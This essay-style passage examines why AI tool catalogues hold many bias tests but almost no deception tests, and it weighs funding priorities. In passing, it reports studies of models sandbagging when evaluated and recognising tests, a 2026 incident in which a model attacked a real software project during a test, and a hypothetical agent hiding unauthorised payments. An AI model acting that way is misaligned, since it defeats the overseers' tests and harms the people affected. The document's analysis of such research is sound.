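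Summerfield and colleagues address several objections. One is that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They answer that an anecdote can reveal a possible danger, but only repetition shows whether it reflects a tendency or a fluke. Another is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whatever its tendencies. They agree but consider this a different risk, since people could tell even a fully compliant model to scheme. They concede that AI differs from chimpanzees in one respect: AI systems are improving quickly, so a perfect study might arrive too late.

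Later work addresses some of these objections. The OpenAI and Apollo study reports rates across many environments and tests a cause by editing the model's reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya include a control with two versions of a test: a high score blocks the model's release in the first, and a low score blocks it in the second. During training, the model talked increasingly about being evaluated only in the first version, which gave it a reason to underperform. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how features of a scenario affect unsanctioned behaviour. Whether the bad action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that models respond more to the scenario's story than to the consequences of their actions.

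The objection about contrived scenarios is harder to answer with another scenario. The UK institute's July 2026 incident is more persuasive, because Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test that was not designed to tempt it to do so. But it was pursuing its assigned task, so the incident is better evidence of autonomy risk than of a hidden agenda. The two sides may be closer than they seem. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Schoen, who works at Apollo, doubts that today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term schemes, but adds that a model with such a scheme could look identical to one that was only gaming a test.

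All of this makes a deception test awkward to list. A catalogue entry has to describe in 80 words what the tool measures, and researchers still disagree about whether some of the behaviour is scheming or just obedience to confusing instructions. The controls that would settle this disagreement also add work, because a careful test needs the dessert version as well as the shutdown version.

### What organisations can check

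In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing in Britain, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more generally that because auditors need something to check, organisations arrange their work to produce it. Auditors also tend to examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. For example, it's much easier for an inspector to confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure than to find out whether the staff are kind to patients.

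This suggests that AI catalogues will have few tests for whatever is hard to measure, and that people will offer documents about control instead. The 20 newest OECD entries fit this fairly well. They include a checklist for the risks of AI agents and a register of what each agent may do, but no test of whether an agent stays within its limits. Transparency ranks first in the full catalogue, which also fits, because anyone can check that a company has published a document.

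Power was writing about organisations that face audits, though, not programmers who make free software. It's also easy to find examples that fit an argument this broad. Explainability is a better test because it's hard to measure but well known. The OECD principles name it, the catalogue has a label for it, and someone refused a loan would obviously want an explanation. If measurability matters, explainability should still have few tools, and Papademas and colleagues found that it came well behind the leading objectives.

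The result is less clear than it looks, because explainability software is easy to package. SHAP, a popular free program, divides a model's output among its inputs. If an applicant scores 80 points below the average, SHAP might attribute 60 of those points to her short credit history and 20 to her income. The calculation takes three lines of code. But SHAP can't calculate whether the applicant understands the explanation or could use it to challenge the decision. To find out, somebody would have to recruit people, show them explanations and check whether they could predict the model's next decision.

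So explainability partly supports the claim. The count may be low because success is hard to measure, but it may also be low because a few good packages have left little room for others, or because people have labelled some explainability tools as transparency, which the OECD groups with explainability in a single principle.

Environmental sustainability had few tools in 2025, even though electricity use is about as easy to measure as anything in AI. A shortage of buyers explains this better than difficulty of measurement. Digital security also had few tools, but neither explanation fits, since companies want it and testers can measure much of it. Security companies may have other places to advertise.

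Neither ease of measurement nor demand therefore seems to be enough on its own to produce many tools. Deception is hard to measure and tests for it have few buyers, so we can't tell from their absence which factor matters more. Autonomy risk may provide a better test over the next few years. A shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds will have a table that lists each refund, its amount and whether a person approved it. Counting the refunds that broke the rules is no harder than calculating a demographic parity difference, and many shops might want to do it. If demand and measurability are the main causes, tests of this kind should reach the catalogues well before deception tests do.

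## What the pattern implies for research and funding

A funder who found many bias tools in the catalogues and almost no deception tests might fund more deception tests. That makes sense if researchers have neglected deception, but less sense if laboratories and government institutes already handle it, or if nobody yet knows how to build a test worth distributing. Some people think the current balance is right because bias and privacy violations hurt people now. All four explanations could be partly true, but each would justify funding different work.

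### How much research there is

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counts research papers instead of tools. Silva used AI models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on the safety of highly capable systems rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Papers on ethics, which includes fairness and privacy, stayed between 5% and 7% and were at 6.0% in 2025.

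By 2025, then, the two fields were about the same size. Very little of the safety research was about deception, though.

| Main subject | Field | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | Ethics | 1,778 |
| Privacy | Ethics | 949 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | Safety | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Safety | 422 |
| Alignment training | Safety | 398 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help supervise AI) | Safety | 113 |
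| Monitoring | Safety | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | Safety | 14 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 11 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | Safety | 2 |

That is 127 papers on fairness for every one on deception. The real gap is smaller, because each paper is counted under only one main subject, and a study that searches a model's internals for signs of lying would probably count as interpretability. But even if one in twenty of the interpretability papers were about deception, there would be about 52 deception papers in total, and fairness papers would still outnumber them 34 to 1.

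Counting only conference papers also leaves out blog posts and company reports, where OpenAI, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute have published much of their work on scheming. The 6.4% also depends on a narrow definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, counts 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety with an American author between 2019 and 2024 on its *AI safety* page. That is more than five times the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found from all countries.

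### Neglected, or handled elsewhere?

The paper count is a weak argument for more funding, because it doesn't show how much research on deception would be enough. Incentives provide a better argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which the maker of an AI system doesn't bear the full cost of harm to third parties and may spend too little on preventing it. This applies to bias too, but a loss of control could hurt a great many people who had never bought or used the product.

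Another argument is that deception interferes with other research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries thought most urgent after a meeting in May 2026. It describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as now a major obstacle to safety testing in practice. Chatbots can recognise bias tests too, so research on this behaviour would also help people who care only about bias.

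The case that research on deception is neglected would be weaker if AI companies showed that they had, say, hundreds of staff studying it without publishing. The shortage of papers would then be a sign of secrecy. Still, however much Anthropic has spent on the problem, METR's reviewers didn't think its risk report came close to ruling out misalignment. That is a reason to think the problem is unsolved, but it doesn't prove that money would solve it.

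Alternatively, the work may be happening in the right place. A shop that rents a model for customer service shouldn't have to test whether the model schemes. The developer can test it once for all its customers, just as a drug company runs trials so that pharmacists don't have to.

International bodies have begun to split the subject in this way. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in the 2025 International AI Safety Report but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. They hope the report will complement other assessments of the broader concerns, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. The OECD developed the 2026 report's scenarios for how AI might progress by 2030, so it does work on the most advanced systems, though not through its catalogue.

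A division of labour only works if someone covers each part of the job. Bengio and colleagues explain that loss of control would depend on a system's capabilities and propensities, and on what people let it access and do. The developer can test the model, but a shop that deploys it as an agent decides whether it may issue refunds or delete records. The developer's tests don't cover the shop's particular set-up, and the newest catalogue entries don't include a test for it either.

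Silva points out that most AI developers' safety frameworks, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination. A company might therefore hold back a model because of its hacking score but have no equivalent rule for a model that works worse for Black users. The catalogues' many bias tools don't make up for this, because most developers haven't promised to act on the results.

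### Methods that haven't settled

Perhaps there are few deception tests because careful researchers don't want to distribute them yet. Bengio and colleagues call research on measuring AI's capabilities and effects "immature and fragmented", and the *AI Index report*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes such measurements as increasingly hard to rely on.

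The obstacles differ from one problem to another. Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature for preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The remaining obstacles there are a lack of common standards and adoption, and safeguards that people can easily strip out. A catalogue could help with adoption, since people have to find a detection tool before they can use it. For loss of control, Casper and Mindermann are still asking for evaluations that work when the model can detect that it is being tested, and a catalogue can't help until those evaluations exist.

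So a funder with £1 million might reasonably spend it on distribution for the abuse images and on basic research for deception.

Immature methods can explain why good deception tests are rare, but not why even poor ones are missing from the newest entries. The catalogues have never been limited to tools with settled methods. Kaye and Dixon, for example, found items with unsuitable measures in the OECD catalogue.

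### The case for putting present harms first

Researchers have already documented harms from AI in hiring, health care and speech recognition, such as software wrongly rejecting job applicants, and ordinary organisations can do something about them. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, and reported that experts disagree about whether it will ever be likely. On that evidence, a public catalogue meant for ordinary organisations *should* contain more bias tests than deception tests.

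Silva thinks even the present balance gives too little weight to people AI already harms. Silva draws on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican philosopher who holds that Western thought treats the well-being of white, middle-class men as the well-being of humanity. On this view, whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a mere bias depends on who suffers it rather than how bad it is.

The conference papers partly support this. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. Several teams found that one safety measure, filtering toxic language, disadvantages people who write in African American English, but they framed and published this work as ethics.

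Part of the result follows from the definitions, since under the sorting rules, social bias in language models usually counts as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also counts the words researchers use for racial harm, however the paper is labelled. Researchers described the harm in safety terms in only 3 of 254 papers about race.

Silva also follows earlier critics in tracing the AI safety movement's ideas back to eugenics. That history may help explain whom the movement overlooks, but it isn't evidence about whether a given model deceives its testers. Fairness accounts for 1,778 papers, while deception, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risks together account for 28, so the figures don't show researchers abandoning work on bias to study catastrophic risks. The critics have a stronger point about the trend, because safety's share grew about thirteenfold while the share for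 ethics barely changed.

Evidence that models are already acting without authorisation would count against leaving the balance as it is. The Claude Mythos 5 incident in July 2026 makes the danger harder to dismiss as speculative. Bengio and colleagues couldn't take account of it because they used research published before December 2025.

The pattern is also a sign that extra bias tools no longer help much. If a catalogue has 200 fairness toolkits and no deception tests, bias may well be the more urgent problem, but the 201st toolkit will probably calculate the same ratios as the other 200. A funder who puts bias first might do better to pay for enforcement, or for research with the people affected, than for another tool.

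### The argument at the AI summits

Governments have had a version of this argument at international summits. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted references to "AI safety" in the summit declarations. There were 15 at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 14 in Seoul in 2024, 6 in Paris in 2025 and none in New Delhi in February 2026, where governments wrote of "secure and trusted AI" instead. Over the same period, the number of countries endorsing the declaration rose from 28 to 92.

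The change in language can't have caused the gap in the catalogues, because the OECD's 2021 sample already had no deception tools two years before the first summit.

Balaraman Ravindran, an IIT Madras computer scientist who chaired the Indian summit's safety working group, defended the change in an interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). According to Carnegie India's summary, he thinks it would have been "the wrong entry point" to lead with existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster), because poorer countries could use AI to improve basic health care, education and public services for many people. He said that opening that conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" isn't the right way to frame it.

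If Ravindran's one-in-a-million figure is right, he has a good case. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, and better health care for a large country could easily save more lives. If the chance is 1%, the average is 80 million deaths. Ravindran seems to have picked his figure to make a point, and Bengio and colleagues don't offer one. Much of the disagreement about the right entry point may be about this probability.

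Ravindran doesn't want anyone to stop studying extreme risks, but he thinks there are enough researchers to cover everything and that work on wider social harms shouldn't have to wait. Asked whether the next dollar should go to alignment, interpretability or governance, he chose governance. The risk he considers most overlooked is people's emotional dependence on AI, which doesn't fit neatly under bias, privacy or deception.

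He also said that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, international collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to show how many events were about loss of control. The summit's most relevant product for tool makers is the Trusted AI Commons. Its main weakness, which Singh and Ravindran discuss, is that it didn't attract enough money to develop anything, so for now it can only collect what others have built.

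Poorer countries may have more reason to worry about deception than this framing suggests. Ravindran himself is concerned that two countries control the most capable models. A health ministry that uses an imported model to sort patients bears the consequences of anything the developer's tests miss, and it can't easily run its own tests. Indian researchers are certainly interested in safety in the broad sense. ETO counts 2,327 safety articles with an Indian author between 2019 and 2024, and yearly output grew almost sixteenfold over that period.

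Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in 2027, could start talks on a shared institution, similar to the particle physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models. The institution would give developing countries and small companies access to evaluations they couldn't afford alone. The United States has said it strongly opposes any global governance of AI, so such an institution might have to begin without the country where many leading developers are based.

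### Is this "undone science"?

In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) define undone science as research that civil society groups think would benefit society broadly, but that funders and scientists have ignored or left unfinished. They argue that it goes undone because the groups who want it lack money and influence, not through simple oversight. Governments and companies set most research agendas, so scientists tend to study what suits those with power.

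Research on deception fits this description badly in one respect, because some of the richest companies in the world want it and can pay for it themselves. Independent testing fits better, because universities, consumer groups and the governments of small countries might want to know whether a model deceives but lack the access and computing power to find out.

Undone science can also go unnoticed in a subject with many tools, such as fairness. Of the 6,408 safety and ethics papers that Silva confirmed, only 77 name Black or African-diaspora communities. A catalogue may offer dozens of programs that compare approval rates while hardly anyone studies how a particular community experiences a particular system.

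Asking for more deception tests might prop up a system that can't work. Campaigners made this objection to chemical testing in a case that Frickel and colleagues describe. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and a US-Canadian advisory body wanted industry to phase out most uses of chlorine. Regulators were checking chlorinated chemicals one at a time and restricting those they could prove harmful. The campaigners replied that there were tens of thousands of these substances, if not more, which was too many to ever test them all. They called for regulators to presume the whole class dangerous and make companies prove which uses were safe and essential.

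Deception tests could go the same way if evaluators have to write new ones for every model and situation. The money might then do more good if it went towards limiting what AI agents can access, or if the law required developers to prove their models safe. The comparison is imperfect because there are only a few leading developers and software can repeat a test thousands of times. But developers asked for proof would also struggle to provide it, since Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

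### Changing the catalogues

The simplest change would be to add a label for loss of control. One person spending five minutes on each entry could check the descriptions of 1,000 entries in about 83 hours. Users could then find the relevant tools, and funders could see how few there are.

The main drawback would be confusion, because vendors would have a reason to claim the label for agent registers, shutdown checklists and general risk frameworks. Within a year the subject might look well covered even if none of the tools tested how a model behaves. The OECD could reduce this problem by separating tools that measure an AI system's behaviour from tools that restrict it.

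A maturity grade would address quality. The lowest grade could mean that only the makers had tried the tool, the middle one that outsiders had repeated the results, and the highest that someone had compared the results with what happened in real use. The maturity field in the OECD's 2021 framework isn't enough, because makers can fill it in themselves.

Independent grading would be expensive. At two days per tool, one person would need more than eight years to assess the 938 tools in the 2025 catalogue. The OECD would also have to vouch for tools, which it currently avoids through disclaimers, and deal with complaints from companies that got low grades. The OECD could start with the few tools that claim to test for deception. Those grades would need an expiry date, because developers can train models on public tests.

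Without a grade, people may trust an immature test too much. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its accounts agent hides unauthorised payments. It runs a test that never flags an honest agent but catches only one dishonest agent in ten, because the rest recognise the test. If the result is clean, the chance that the agent is dishonest falls only from 10% to about 9%.

Now suppose the company has been having a person approve large payments, and this check catches nine out of ten bad ones. Reassured by the test, the company drops the approvals. The expected number of bad payments that get through rises about ninefold, so the company would have been safer without the test.

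Something similar can happen with established benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Governments could also commission the missing tools. The British government has an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If a test costs £300,000, as in the earlier example, the whole fund would pay for 36 tests, with almost nothing left for maintenance or other kinds of assurance.

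Qualified people may be scarcer than money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the AI Security Institute to help British assurance firms become trusted suppliers, but they warn against overstretching its technical staff and don't think it should become a research funder. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work. An official who has paid for a deception test will be tempted to require it in contracts. A tool that checks an agent's payments and refunds against its permissions would be a safer first commission.

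The catalogues could also list sensitive tests while keeping the questions private. Each entry would describe what the test measures, who has run it and how to apply for access. Laboratories that won't release their tests might agree to this.

Somebody would have to decide who gets access, and a small university or a health ministry in a poor country could easily be among the last to get it. Secrecy would also protect bad tests, because outsiders couldn't check them. Frickel and colleagues describe people in Louisiana who took their own air samples near industrial plants and used the results to challenge official claims that the air was safe. Nobody could challenge an AI developer that way with a test they weren't allowed to see. Laboratories could restore some of that scrutiny by publishing each test once they had replaced it.
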